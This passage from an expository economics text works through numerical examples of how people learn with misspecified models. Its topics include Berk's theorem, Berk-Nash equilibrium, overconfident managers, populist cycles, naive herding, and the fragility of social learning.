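Barron and Fries tried three remedies: telling investors how the adviser earned her money, giving them a nudge, and giving them some private information about the company. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. An investor who knows the adviser's motive still doesn't know how much to discount the good fit of a story the adviser wrote after seeing the record.

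A stronger warning might reduce persuasion. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered a follow-up experiment for 720 participants. In one version, when an adviser has a conflict of interest, investors see a warning on the decision screen and a reminder that she has no extra information. The plan gives baseline persuasion as 4.8 percentage points. The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 2.7 points, so it could easily fail to detect a warning's effect if the warning reduced persuasion by a quarter.

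### Hope during the pandemic

The best evidence that people accept hopeful stories comes from outside the laboratory, in the study of Covid beliefs by Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial. Ambuehl and Thysen use masks to explain what happens in an epidemic when people choose the more hopeful story. Suppose masks reduce infections. If nearly everyone wears one, infections are low, and the story that masks do nothing is the hopeful one, because it implies that infections would stay low without the bother of masks. As people adopt that story and stop wearing masks, infections rise. The story that masks work then becomes the hopeful one, because it implies that wearing them would bring infections down. Beliefs should therefore keep shifting between the two stories.

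Angrisani and colleagues' model fits the way beliefs changed during the pandemic, but as Ambuehl and Thysen point out, field data of this kind can't rule out many other explanations. People who were tired of masks might have stopped wearing them first and decided afterwards that masks were useless. Health officials and newspapers might also have talked more about precautions when infections were high. In the laboratory, unlike in the pandemic, researchers can change the outcome a story leads people to expect while holding everything else fixed.

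People were also less able to check their beliefs in the pandemic than in the Zurich experiment. No one had a chart of infections with everything else held fixed, and one person's mask had little effect on the number of infections in her town. Hopeful beliefs may be common under these conditions even if they are rare among people who can look up the answer and will bear the consequences of a mistake.

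### When checking is not enough

Ambuehl and Thysen deliberately gave subjects problems that the data could settle. They left out pairs of graphs that imply the same correlations, such as the two stories about adverts and sales. They also used exact correlations, so an adviser could not exploit chance patterns in the data. In Barron and Fries's experiment, by contrast, the record was so short that a false story could fit it as well as the true one, or better.

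Unrecorded causes create a similar problem. Charles and Kendall told their subjects that there were no hidden variables, but an employee deciding whether to take an MBA can't be sure of that.

Data can settle the matter only if people look at them. The Zurich subjects had to stay in the laboratory for at least 75 minutes, so they gained little by hurrying. Ambuehl and Thysen also ran online pilot sessions, where subjects could leave as soon as they finished, and more than 80% of them never opened a chart.

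## Why more data does not correct a wrong model

More data doesn't always help. If a person's model excludes the truth, as the diner's did when her two restaurants were equally good, updating by Bayes' rule leads them to whichever possibility in the model fits the data best.

### The closest wrong answer

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the person flipping it is sure that the figure is either 30% or 80%. She starts by thinking the two are equally likely. Each head multiplies her odds in favor of 80% by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. After 60 heads and 40 tails, her odds are about 6,200 to 1 in favor of 80%.

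The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a model's predicted frequencies match the true ones. If the true chance of heads is p and the model gives q, the divergence is

K = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For this coin,

K(30%) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

K(80%) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

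The logarithm of her odds in favor of 80% grows by the difference, about 0.087, per flip on average. After 100 flips it has typically grown by 8.7, which gives the odds of 6,200 to 1 above. After 200 flips, the odds are typically about 39 million to 1. Her prior hardly matters, since even if she had begun 99.9% sure of 30%, about 80 flips would usually bring her to even odds.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian's belief concentrates on the versions of her model that have the smallest divergence from the truth. If her model includes the truth, she finds it, because its divergence is zero. If it doesn't, Eyster and Rabin's limit on confident mistakes no longer applies.

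Individual records vary around these averages. After 100 flips, nearly a quarter of people with this model would have seen 56 heads or fewer and would favor 30%. After 1,000 flips, only about one in 200 would. If two versions are equally far from the truth, belief never settles. The diner who insists that one of two equally good restaurants must be better will swing forever between being nearly certain that A is better and being nearly certain that B is.

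### When people's actions affect the data

The coin flipper's beliefs don't affect the coin, but in many cases people act on what they believe, and their actions change what they see next. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, defines an equilibrium for such cases. It is a steady state in which each person takes the best action given her belief, and her belief gives weight only to the versions of her model that are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is weighted by how often she takes each action, so the results of actions she never takes don't count. Spiegler's personal equilibrium for the dieter uses the same idea.

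Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. One of their examples, which comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Her remarks have no effect, because students' results vary only by luck. Students therefore usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. If she praises everything above average and criticizes everything below it, the students she criticizes improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises decline by the same amount.

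Her model doesn't allow for this. She assumes that the next performance will be like the last one, plus or minus the effect of her remark, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. She starts criticizing even fairly good performances. If an undeserved remark lowers her payoff by 1.8 times the distance between the performance and the average, then in equilibrium she criticizes all but the top 16% of performances. If undeserved remarks lower her payoff by almost nothing, she criticizes nearly every performance.

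### Blaming the employee

In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) model a person who is certain that her ability is higher than it is. Her results depend on her ability, on outside circumstances, and on how well her actions suit those circumstances. Because she is certain of her ability, she blames the circumstances when results disappoint her.

Here is a version with invented numbers. A manager decides how much freedom to give an employee. Apart from luck, their output is

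manager's ability + employee's ability − ½ × (gap between freedom and employee's ability)

The manager and the employee each have an ability of 50, so the right amount of freedom is 50, which produces an output of 100. The manager thinks her own ability is 60, but she starts with a correct view of the employee's. She keeps each level of freedom long enough to learn its average output.

| Round | Freedom she gives | Output she expects | Actual output | New estimate of employee |
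|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | 100 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 103.3 | 96.7 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 38.9 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 35.9 |
| 4 | 35.9 | 95.9 | 93.0 | 34.0 |
| Eventually | 30 | 90 | 90 | 30 |

In the first round, output is 10 lower than she expected. She concludes that the employee is less able than she thought and that she has therefore given too much freedom. An ability of 43.3 would explain the result exactly, since 60 + 43.3 − ½ × 6.7 = 100, so she cuts the employee's freedom to 43.3. Output falls because the employee's ability is actually higher than that, but she takes the fall as further evidence of low ability. She keeps cutting until freedom reaches 30, where output matches what she expects.

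If company rules had fixed the employee's freedom at 50, the manager's estimate would have stayed at 43.3 and output at 100. Because she can adjust that freedom as she learns, her error about the employee triples and output falls by 10 units. Changing ½ to 0.8 in the formula makes the wrong amount of freedom more damaging. She then ends up believing that the employee has no ability, and output falls to 60. Heidhues and colleagues prove this pattern more generally and compare it with the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" in management research, in which a manager's tighter control lowers an employee's motivation and performance.

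She may also quit. Suppose she could get 95 from another project. After the fourth round, she thinks she and the employee can produce at most 94, so she leaves a partnership that could have produced 100. A manager with a realistic view of herself would have stayed.

Underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence. If the manager thinks her ability is 40, the first results are better than she expected, so she decides that the employee is excellent and gives the employee too much freedom. This lowers output, which leads her to lower her estimate of the employee. Her estimate settles at 56.7, and output at 96.7. In this kind of problem, the loss from underconfidence is always smaller than the underconfidence, but the loss from overconfidence can be many times larger than the overconfidence.

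Overconfidence is harmless if the manager only has to decide how hard to work herself and the right answer depends on the pair's total ability. She will correctly put the total at 100, so crediting herself with 60 and the employee with 40 doesn't affect her decision.

The experiment in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory. Overconfident subjects formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about their circumstances, and letting them experiment and gather new information sometimes made matters worse.

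### Beliefs that settle and behavior that doesn't

The manager's estimate moves in the same direction each round, by less and less. Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs converge in a broad class of such problems, but beliefs based on a wrong model don't always converge.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* describes a seller who can charge either 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns more. He believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but his model doesn't allow a line as steep as the true one. If he always charges the low price, the line that best fits his sales implies that he would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100 instead of 68. So he tries the high price, sells about 2 units and returns to the low price. As he keeps charging the low price, the bad experience counts for less in his estimates, and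 the high price looks better again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which he charges the high price one time in 36.

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) show that the share of time a person spends on each action can settle even if she never stops switching between actions. In other cases, the shares never settle either. Her long-run belief depends on these shares because they determine which version of her model fits best.

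### Taking turns in government

In politics, a group's beliefs can settle while governments keep changing. *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2021) describes two groups that both want less crime. One group knows that policing and social programs both help, while the other thinks that only policing does. The group that expects better results from its own policy wins the election, because its supporters think they have more at stake and vote in greater numbers.

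Suppose the reduction in crime is 4 × policing + 3 × social programs, and the budget limits the sum of the squares of the two amounts to 1. The best policy is 0.8 of policing and 0.6 of social programs, which reduces crime by 5. The policing-only group would spend everything on policing, which reduces crime by 4.

Neither group can stay in power forever. If the policing-only group governed for a long time, it would learn that its policy yields 4. The other group knows it could get 5, so it would win the next election. But if the other group governed for a long time, the policing-only group would see a result of 5 from just 0.8 units of policing. Because it gives policing all the credit, it would conclude that each unit is worth 5/0.8 = 6.25. It would then expect 6.25 from its own policy and win power back.

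In the long run, the policing-only group's estimate of policing's effect settles at 5 instead of the true 4, and the group governs four ninths of the time. If the true effects of policing and social programs were 3 and 4, its estimate would still settle at 5, but the group would govern only three eighths of the time. The more important the policies a group ignores, the more it overestimates the effects of the others and the less time it spends in power. Bad luck speeds up changes of government, because a bad result lowers the governing group's expectations more than the opposition's.

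Levy and colleagues use this to explain why populist movements keep coming back with simple and extreme policies. The theory covers only one feature of populism, its simple view of causes. It also assumes that whoever expects the most wins the election, so it leaves out voters who turn against a government over its record but expect little from the alternative.

Heidhues and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of government limit self-defeating learning, since neither side has long to act on its own mistakes. In Levy and colleagues' model, these changes sustain the mistake. A group that considers only policing would learn exactly how effective policing is if it governed permanently. It overestimates policing because it also learns from periods when its opponents were funding social programs.

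### Wouldn't people notice?

The coin flipper is almost certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, yet it has landed heads only 60 times in 100. If she were right, the chance of 60 or fewer heads would be about four in a million. She misses this because she only compares 80% with 30%, which fits even worse. If she checked her forecast against the results, she would know that something was wrong before anyone suggested a better figure.

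The policing-only group could also notice its errors. It expects 5 in office but gets 4, and when it is in opposition it expects the government to get 4 but sees it get 5. These errors never go away, though random variation may hide them for a time.

The manager is in a different position because her forecasts eventually come true. Heidhues and colleagues show that even if she reviewed an unlimited number of results, the good and bad luck she inferred from them would look just as she expected. To discover the mistake, she would have to vary her behavior, which she sees no reason to do. If someone made her give the employee a freedom of 50 now and then, she would expect 80 and get 100.

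People may also fail to keep the data that would expose a mistake. Joshua Schwartzstein argued in 2014 that a person who thinks a variable is probably irrelevant won't pay attention to it or find out that it matters. He developed the idea further with Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch and Matthew Rabin. In their joint work, according to Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), people realize that their model is wrong if they see something implausible, but they look only at data that the model makes relevant.

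The coin flipper, for example, needs to remember only her current odds. Nine heads in a row would give odds of about 6,800 to 1, close to those she reached after 60 heads in 100 flips. If she remembers only the odds, she can't tell that there were too few heads. Levy and colleagues defend their model similarly, suggesting that a group may have no data on policies it considers irrelevant. This defense is less convincing for voters, who would only have to remember who was in office and how things went.

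Even someone who notices that their model fits the data poorly may attribute this to chance. In the model of Montiel Olea and colleagues, forecasters who leave out important variables normally lose to rivals once data are plentiful. But if they think they already know how much of the outcome is due to chance, they don't treat the poor fit as a reason to doubt their forecasts, and they can remain the most confident however much data arrives.

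### When a better explanation is available

Ba studies a person who compares her model with a rival. The person switches if the rival makes the record sufficiently more likely, say 20 times as likely. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. If someone suggests to the coin flipper that the figure might be 60%, she will typically switch after about two dozen flips. The rival doesn't have to be exactly right, and she would also eventually switch to 70%. Ba proves that if any rival can replace a model, some slight modification of that model can too. A wrong model is more likely to persist if the person considers only certain modifications. For example, someone who thinks a curved relationship is straight might try other straight lines but never a curve.

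A wrong model can persist against every rival, including the true model, only if it leads people to act in a way that makes its predictions exactly right. The manager ends up with such a model. At a freedom of 30, she expects 60 + 30 = 90. A colleague who knows that both abilities are 50 also expects 90, because 50 + 50 − ½ × 20 = 90. More results at that level of freedom can't show which of them is right.

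The manager's earlier results don't fit her final view. When she gave the employee a freedom of 50, output was 100, but her final view implies that it should have been 80. If she still has those records, the colleague may be able to persuade her. Ba shows that a wrong model can withstand every rival model only when people start with beliefs close to the ones they will end up with. The manager in the table didn't start that way, but someone who started out convinced that the employee was hopeless would have no such records.

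A mistake can last when it keeps people from seeing evidence against it. In Ba's model of investing, an extreme pessimist stays out of the stock market and sees nothing to contradict her, while an extreme optimist trades and learns what the market is like. Ko's disappointed buyers keep their mistaken beliefs for the same reason as the pessimist. Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence, because an overconfident person's beliefs about her circumstances reinforce themselves.

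Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani use a different test, which Ba also describes. A few people in a large population begin to consider more possibilities than everyone else, and their model spreads if it leads to actions that pay better. A model that fits badly can survive this test. If the coin flipper only bets on heads or tails at even odds, she bets on heads, as she would if she knew the truth. Her mistake costs her money only when the exact probability of heads matters, for instance if she pays 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads and is worth 60 cents.

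Considering more rival models doesn't always help. Ba shows that a person who can consider any number of rivals may abandon even the true model, because one of them will happen to fit the past better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's brokers take advantage of this when they choose a story after seeing the record. She can keep the true model if she compares only a few rivals and demands a much better fit before she switches, but this caution also makes it harder to abandon a wrong model. If the coin flipper required a rival to make the record 1,000 times as likely as her own model does, instead of 20 times, she would typically need about 60 flips to accept the truth.

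## Learning from others' choices with a wrong model of them

A person's model can also be wrong about other people. A diner who sees a full restaurant has to judge how many of the customers chose it on their own evidence and how many followed the crowd. Eyster and Rabin study people who don't make this judgment and instead treat every earlier choice as if it were based only on the chooser's private information. Eyster and Rabin call this naive inference and attribute it to inattention to how others learned, rather than to a belief that others are too foolish to learn from a crowd.

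In the restaurant queue, where each tip is right 70% of the time, naive diners choose the same restaurants as correct reasoners, so they are wrong just as often. But after seeing a hundred people in a row enter A, a correct reasoner infers only two tips from their choices and is 84.5% sure that A is better, while a naive one infers a hundred and is practically certain.

### Why the first tip counts most

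When actions track beliefs finely, correct reasoners converge on the truth, but naive ones can still go badly wrong.

Suppose people bet publicly, one after another, on which restaurant is better, and the size of each bet reveals exactly how sure the person is. If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the odds, independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Let one unit be an ordinary tip, with positive numbers favoring A and negative ones favoring B. Write s₁ for the first person's own evidence, a₁ for the belief her bet reveals, and so on. Each naive person adds up all the earlier bets and then adds her own evidence:

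a₁ = s₁

a₂ = a₁ + s₂ = s₁ + s₂

a₃ = a₁ + a₂ + s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃

a₄ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + s₄ = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄

The third person counts s₁ twice, because it is in both the first and second bets. The fourth person counts it four times, because it is in the first bet once, the second once and the third twice. In general, person t gives the evidence of each earlier person τ a weight of 2^(t−1−τ) and her own a weight of 1. The first person's evidence therefore always carries half of the total weight, and the second person's carries half of the rest.

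A correct reasoner knows that the third bet already includes all the information in the first two. She therefore adds her own evidence to a₃ alone, which gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, with equal weights.

In the next table, B is the better restaurant. The first person happens to have misleading evidence worth two tips for A, and each of the next five has one tip for B.

| Person | Own evidence | Correct total | Correct belief in A | Naive total | Naive belief in A |
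|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | 84.5% | +2 | 84.5% |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 70% | +1 | 70% |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 50% | +2 | 84.5% |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 30% | +4 | 96.7% |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | 15.5% | +8 | 99.9% |
| 6 | −1 | −3 | 7.3% | +16 | over 99.999% |

The naive crowd becomes more and more certain of A even though five tips in a row favor B. The sixth person would need evidence worth more than 17 ordinary tips to bet on B, and this figure nearly doubles with each new person.

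Eyster and Rabin prove that lasting false certainty is possible even if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, because strong enough evidence may not arrive in time. They simulated a case in which private evidence ranges from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive. By the tenth person, about 11% of naive bettors were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2% of correct reasoners. Naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, repaired a gap in the original proof of this claim without changing the conclusion.

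A naive crowd that stays moderately confident is probably wrong. If its belief in A remains between 90% and 99% for a long time, only a steady run of private evidence for B can be keeping it from rising.

Unlike a correct reasoner, a naive one can be worse off on average for watching others. Suppose people report a probability, and the penalty is the fourth power of the distance between the report and the truth. Someone who always reports 50%, whatever she sees, has an average penalty of 1/16. A naive person late in the line has an average penalty of about 1/9, because she is certain and wrong about one time in nine. (With a squared penalty, watching would still help her, since the figures would be 1/4 and 1/9.)

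A person's own experience may not correct her mistakes either. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and get new private evidence each time. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but together they can all become certain of the wrong answer. The weight on early evidence grows more slowly here, by a factor of about 1.6 each turn instead of 2, because nobody double-counts evidence she knows she has already used.

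Naive inference is harmless when each person sees only the choice of the person before her. She adds that one choice to her own evidence, so she counts everything once, even though she misunderstands what the choice was based on. Naive people also don't overcount evidence that everybody can see, such as a published review, because they know that other people's choices already reflect it.

Avoiding the mistake can be difficult. Suppose two people bet at the same time, then two more bet after seeing those bets, and a fifth person sees all four. Each of the second pair's bets contains the first pair's evidence, so adding up the second pair's bets counts that evidence twice. The fifth person has to subtract the first pair's bets:

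a₅ = a₃ + a₄ − a₁ − a₂ + s₅

The more the first pair favored A, the less a later observer should favor it, given what the second pair did. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that correct reasoning often requires this kind of "anti-imitation", and they doubt that people who see all their neighbors pick the same restaurant, stock or drug fully discount the repetition.

### Misjudging how many people are copying

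Most people realize that others copy to some extent. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, studies what happens when they misjudge how much. In her model, some people see all earlier choices, while others see none and act only on their own evidence. Those who see earlier choices know that both types exist but may be wrong about the proportions.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 diners are watchers and 20 are independent, and that tips are right 70% of the time. Once a herd has formed on A, all the watchers go there. If A is better, 14 of the independent diners join them, for a total of 94. If B is better, only 6 do, for a total of 86. A watcher who knows the proportions can therefore tell from the total whether A is better. The table gives the totals that watchers with different beliefs would expect.

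| Independent diners per 100, according to the watcher | Diners at A if A is better | Diners at A if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (correct) | 94 | 86 |
| 50 | 85 | 65 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 96.5 |

Suppose B is better but the herd is on A, and the watchers think that 50 in every 100 diners are independent. They see 86 in every 100 at A. That is close to the 85 they would expect if A were better and far above the 65 they would expect if B were, so they become increasingly certain that A is better. Checking their forecasts wouldn't help, because their false belief fits what they see almost perfectly.

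Now suppose the watchers think only 5 are independent, and the herd is on A, which really is better. Six people in every hundred still go to B. The watchers expect 1.5 to do so if A is better and 3.5 if B is, so they take the six as a sign that B is better and eventually switch. A herd on B breaks up for the same reason, so the watchers keep switching forever.

Bohren proves that learning can fail only in these ways in her model. If people greatly overestimate how many others have independent information, they may settle on the truth or on lasting false certainty, depending on how things begin. If they greatly underestimate it, they never settle. They learn the truth if their estimate falls within a range between these extremes, which always includes the correct figure. In this example, the range is about 13 to 29 independent diners per 100. False certainty also becomes impossible if enough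 people really are independent. With tips of this quality, more than about 71 in 100 is enough, because the evidence would then outweigh the mistake of even those watchers who took every choice as independent.

The two failures call for different remedies. Bohren's example is parents who refuse to vaccinate their children because they see others refusing. If they overestimate how many of the others decided independently, a health agency should start its campaign early, because a later one has to be stronger or more frequent to change their minds. The agency can usually stop once most parents vaccinate. If parents assume nearly everyone is copying others, the agency can never stop, because any consensus will break down without continued support. If parents judged correctly how many others decided independently, the campaign's timing would make no difference in the long run.

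### Do people reason like this?

The experiments seem at first to contradict the theory. Eyster and Rabin report that Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 experimental datasets and found that subjects follow earlier choices far less than they should. If naive inference were people's only mistake, they would follow earlier choices at least as often as correct reasoners do.

Eyster and Rabin reply that people may learn too little from any single choice and still fail to notice that a series of choices repeats the same information. The harm comes from giving early choices too much weight relative to later ones, which can happen even if a person gives all of them too little weight relative to her own information. She would never become completely certain, but she could become as confident of the wrong answer as of the right one.

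More direct evidence comes from how people treat long runs of identical choices. Bohren describes an experiment by Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in which some subjects were experts with better private information than everyone else. An expert whose information contradicted a cascade should always have broken it. Experts broke 65% of cascades after two identical choices, but only 15% after five or more, even though the extra choices give a correct reasoner no new information. The subjects' stated beliefs also changed roughly as if every choice had revealed new private information.

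This fits naive inference well, but it doesn't establish how naive people are. In most of these experiments, subjects can only choose A or B, and a naive person and a correct reasoner usually choose the same one. Subjects also don't always follow a cascade when they should, so later choices sometimes contain a little new information.

### When a tiny error is enough

The diners in Bohren's model can misjudge one another by a fair amount and still learn the truth. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) describe a setting in which almost any such error can prevent people from learning it.

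In their model, everyone gets one private piece of evidence at the start and then learns only by meeting others at random and seeing what they chose. Choices depend on taste as well as belief, and the unknown state can lie anywhere in a range. If people know how tastes vary across the population, everyone learns the truth. But for any state in the range, some arbitrarily small mistake about tastes makes everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is.

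Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A restaurant's quality lies between 0 and 100. If people know the quality is q, the percentage who eat there is 20 + 0.6q, since some people will go anywhere and others are hard to please. People think the percentage is 19.4 + 0.62q. They slightly underestimate how much tastes differ, so they slightly exaggerate the effect of quality. Their error is at most 1.4 percentage points at any level of quality.

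Each generation sees only how many people in the previous one ate at the restaurant, and assumes that those people knew its quality. Suppose the true quality is 80 and the first generation knows it. Then 68% eat there. The second generation solves 68 = 19.4 + 0.62q for the quality q and gets 78.4. With that estimate, only 67% eat there, so the third generation's estimate is 76.8. The table also covers a restaurant with a true quality of 10.

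| Generations later | Estimate if the true quality is 80 | Estimate if the true quality is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 66.0 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 39.7 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 31.9 | 29.2 |

Both estimates approach 30. An estimate can last only if the number of people who act on it equals the number that others expect, so 20 + 0.6q = 19.4 + 0.62q, which gives q = 30. This equation doesn't include the true quality. Frick and colleagues say that learning has become "decoupled" from the truth. As people see more choices, their own initial evidence counts for less and less, and those choices depend on the truth only through what other people believe.

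A lone observer with the same misconception would end up only slightly wrong. If she watched customers who always knew that the quality was 80, she would see 68% of them eat there every time, conclude that the quality was 78.4 and keep that estimate. Berk's theorem is reassuring in this case, because her nearly correct model leads her to a nearly correct answer. In the crowd, each generation adds the same small error to the last one's.

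Halving the misconception to 19.7 + 0.61q doesn't help in the long run, because the two formulas still agree only at 30. It does slow the change in beliefs, so closing half the gap takes about 42 generations instead of 21. The theorem concerns where beliefs end up, but with a small error they could take so long to get there that tastes or the restaurant would change first.

Other mistakes lead to different final beliefs. Suppose people know exactly how quality affects how many customers come but overlook fake customers, who add one percentage point to the crowd. Each generation then raises its estimate by about 1.7, until everyone thinks the restaurant is perfect. If the true and imagined formulas agree at several points, there may be several final estimates, and the true quality determines only which one people reach. Frick and colleagues prove that misjudging tastes generally leads to this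 coarse kind of learning, provided that the distributions are mathematically well behaved. Small differences in the truth usually don't change what people finally believe, but occasionally they change it a lot.

### Why another theorem finds learning robust

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that people learn the truth with probability one if everyone's model is close enough to correct. Their framework covers many kinds of mistake, including naive inference, overreaction to evidence and wrong ideas about other people's preferences.

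They make two assumptions that Frick and colleagues don't. The first is that there are only two possible states, such as "A is better" and "B is better". The second is that some people, like the independent diners, always act on their own evidence without learning from the crowd, and everyone else knows such people exist. As a result, at least one action is always more common when A is better than when B is, and another is always more common when B is better, however strongly the crowd believes either.

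The second assumption makes what people learn depend on the truth. A few people who judge for themselves are enough to keep the effect of a small mistake small. In the restaurant example with a true quality of 80, if one person in ten tastes the food before deciding, the number of people who eat there depends partly on the true quality. The estimate then settles at 67.5, or at 72.9 if the misconception is half as large. With no tasters, it would go to 30 in both cases.

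Having few possible states also helps. Suppose everyone knows that the quality is either 20 or 80. If it is 80 and people believe so, 68% eat there. They expected 69% at a quality of 80 and about 32% at 20, so they stay with 80. The small error that made each generation lower its estimate slightly now has no effect, because there is no slightly lower estimate to move to. Frick and colleagues prove that in their own model, with any finite list of states, people learn the truth if their error is small enough, but the largest error that allows this shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. They suggest that a consumer protection agency might sometimes do better to publish vague information than precise figures, if this leaves people with a simpler question.

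According to Bohren and Hauser, small errors can ruin learning even with a short list when their assumption about continuing information doesn't hold.

So the two theorems are compatible, and which one applies depends largely on whether anyone still learns from observing the world directly rather than from other people's choices. Diners taste their food, so real restaurants are a poor example of fragile learning. Frick and colleagues have in mind cases where people don't see the results of their choices for a long time, such as the health effects of a new product or the performance of a politician who hasn't taken office.

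Even where Bohren and Hauser's theorem applies, people may need a model very close to the true one to learn the truth. In the herding example, with 20 independent diners in every 100, watchers learned the truth if they put the number between about 13 and 29. If only 2 in every 100 are independent, they have to put it between about 1.3 and 3. Someone who guesses 5 is off by only three percentage points but can end up permanently certain that the wrong restaurant is better.

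Bohren and Hauser also allow people with different wrong models to watch the same crowd. To find out whether a set of beliefs can last, they suppose that each group is certain of one state or the other and work out how often each action would then occur. They then use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to find which state better fits those frequencies under each group's model. The beliefs can last if the better-fitting state for each group is the one that group is certain of. Two groups can therefore see the same choices and become certain of opposite states. Bohren and Hauser also find that unbiased people can do as badly as biased people if they don't know that others are biased, because they misread those others' choices.

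### When underrating other people helps

Some mistakes about others improve learning. Like the second diner who slightly overrates her own tip, a person who underrates other people's judgment relies more on her own information, so her choices reveal more of it to those who choose later. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) work out how much underrating helps when many people choose one after another.

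In their model, people choose A or B in turn, and private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, though very strong evidence is rare. If people reason correctly, they all choose correctly from some point on. But a herd on the wrong choice may last a very long time before someone has strong enough evidence to break it, so the average number of wrong choices can be infinite.

How many mistakes people make depends on how quickly strong evidence becomes rare, which Arieli and colleagues measure with an exponent α. When q is small, the chance of getting evidence that leaves a person with a doubt of q or less is roughly proportional to q^α. If α is 2, evidence that leaves half as much doubt is about a quarter as common. Correct reasoners make a finite number of mistakes on average only if α is below 1.

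People in the model know how strong their own evidence is, but they may be wrong about the exponent α for everyone else. If they overestimate it by less than 1, the average number of mistakes is finite whatever the true α. For example, when the true α is 2, evidence that leaves half as much doubt is a quarter as common, and it helps if people think that for others it is between a quarter and an eighth as common. They then trust a herd slightly too little, so those with strong evidence against it leave sooner.

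If people overestimate α by 1 or more, they infer so little from others' choices that no herd lasts, even a correct one. If they underestimate α, they infer too much from those choices, and a wrong herd may last forever.

Underrating others benefits people later in the line. Each person who does it makes a worse choice than her information allows, so nobody has a selfish reason to adopt this attitude. Weizsäcker finds that subjects follow others too little, which loses them money in the experiment. In a long enough line, though, the same behavior might help more people than it hurts, provided that they don't underrate others too much.

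### Teaching people to discount copies

One remedy is to teach people how to interpret others' choices. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié (2025) model naive people who choose one after another, each of whom can pay for education before choosing. An educated person interprets all earlier choices correctly, and education may also give her better private evidence. The cost varies from person to person, and everyone can see who paid.

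People buy education if it costs less than they gain from a better chance of choosing correctly. Fedyaeva and colleagues prove that a wrong cascade will break in finite time with probability one if the value of education does not shrink to zero and the chance that an educated person goes against the crowd never falls below some positive minimum. A small subsidy can sharply raise the chance of a break if it leads many more people to buy education.

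Whether these conditions hold depends on what education provides. Suppose the queue has settled on A and education only teaches a diner to read it correctly. She now knows that the long line reflects just two tips, but those still outweigh her own, so she goes to A anyway. Her confidence is more reasonable, but her choice is the same, so she has no reason to pay for the education.

If education also gives her a tip that is right 90% of the time, she should follow that tip even against the queue. This raises her chance of being right from 84.5% to 90%, so if a good dinner is worth $100 more to her than a bad one, she should pay up to $5.50. If one diner in ten has a cost that low and the queue is wrong, each new diner has a 9% chance of breaking away, and the first break takes about 11 diners on average. (If the queue is right, an educated diner leaves it by mistake one time in ten.)

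Naive diners may not follow her. A tip that is right 90% of the time carries as much evidence as about 2.6 ordinary tips. If only two or three people have entered A, her choice makes the next diner rely on their own tip again, but if ten have, naive diners still see a large lead for A and keep choosing it. Education therefore works best early, as with Bohren's health campaign.

The model also overstates how many people would buy lessons. Fedyaeva and colleagues assume that each person compares the cost with the true gain in accuracy, which a naive person cannot know. After seeing A chosen ten times, she puts the odds in its favor at nearly 4,800 to 1, so even free lessons would seem hardly worth her time.

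## When hearing the reasons is worse than seeing the choice

A listener who understands how a rationale came about is, on average, no worse off for hearing it before a single decision. She can ignore it and act as she would have after seeing only the choice, so she changes her plan only when she expects to gain. A particular rationale may still mislead her. The same logic supports Eyster and Rabin's point that watching others never harms a correct reasoner on average.

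But the listener needs to know how often rationales like the speaker's come with wrong answers, whether he saw the results before he explained them, and what he gains if she agrees. If her model of the rationale is wrong, hearing it can leave her worse off than seeing only the choice. Even if her model is right, following the rationale can make her own choice less useful to people who learn from her.

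### An adviser who explains himself

A buyer is choosing between two models of used car. Her test drives point to the better model 80% of the time. An adviser picks the better one 70% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of hers. If she sees only his choice and it conflicts with her test drives, the odds favor her test drives by 12 to 7. So she should follow her test drives whatever he chooses, and she will be right 80% of the time.

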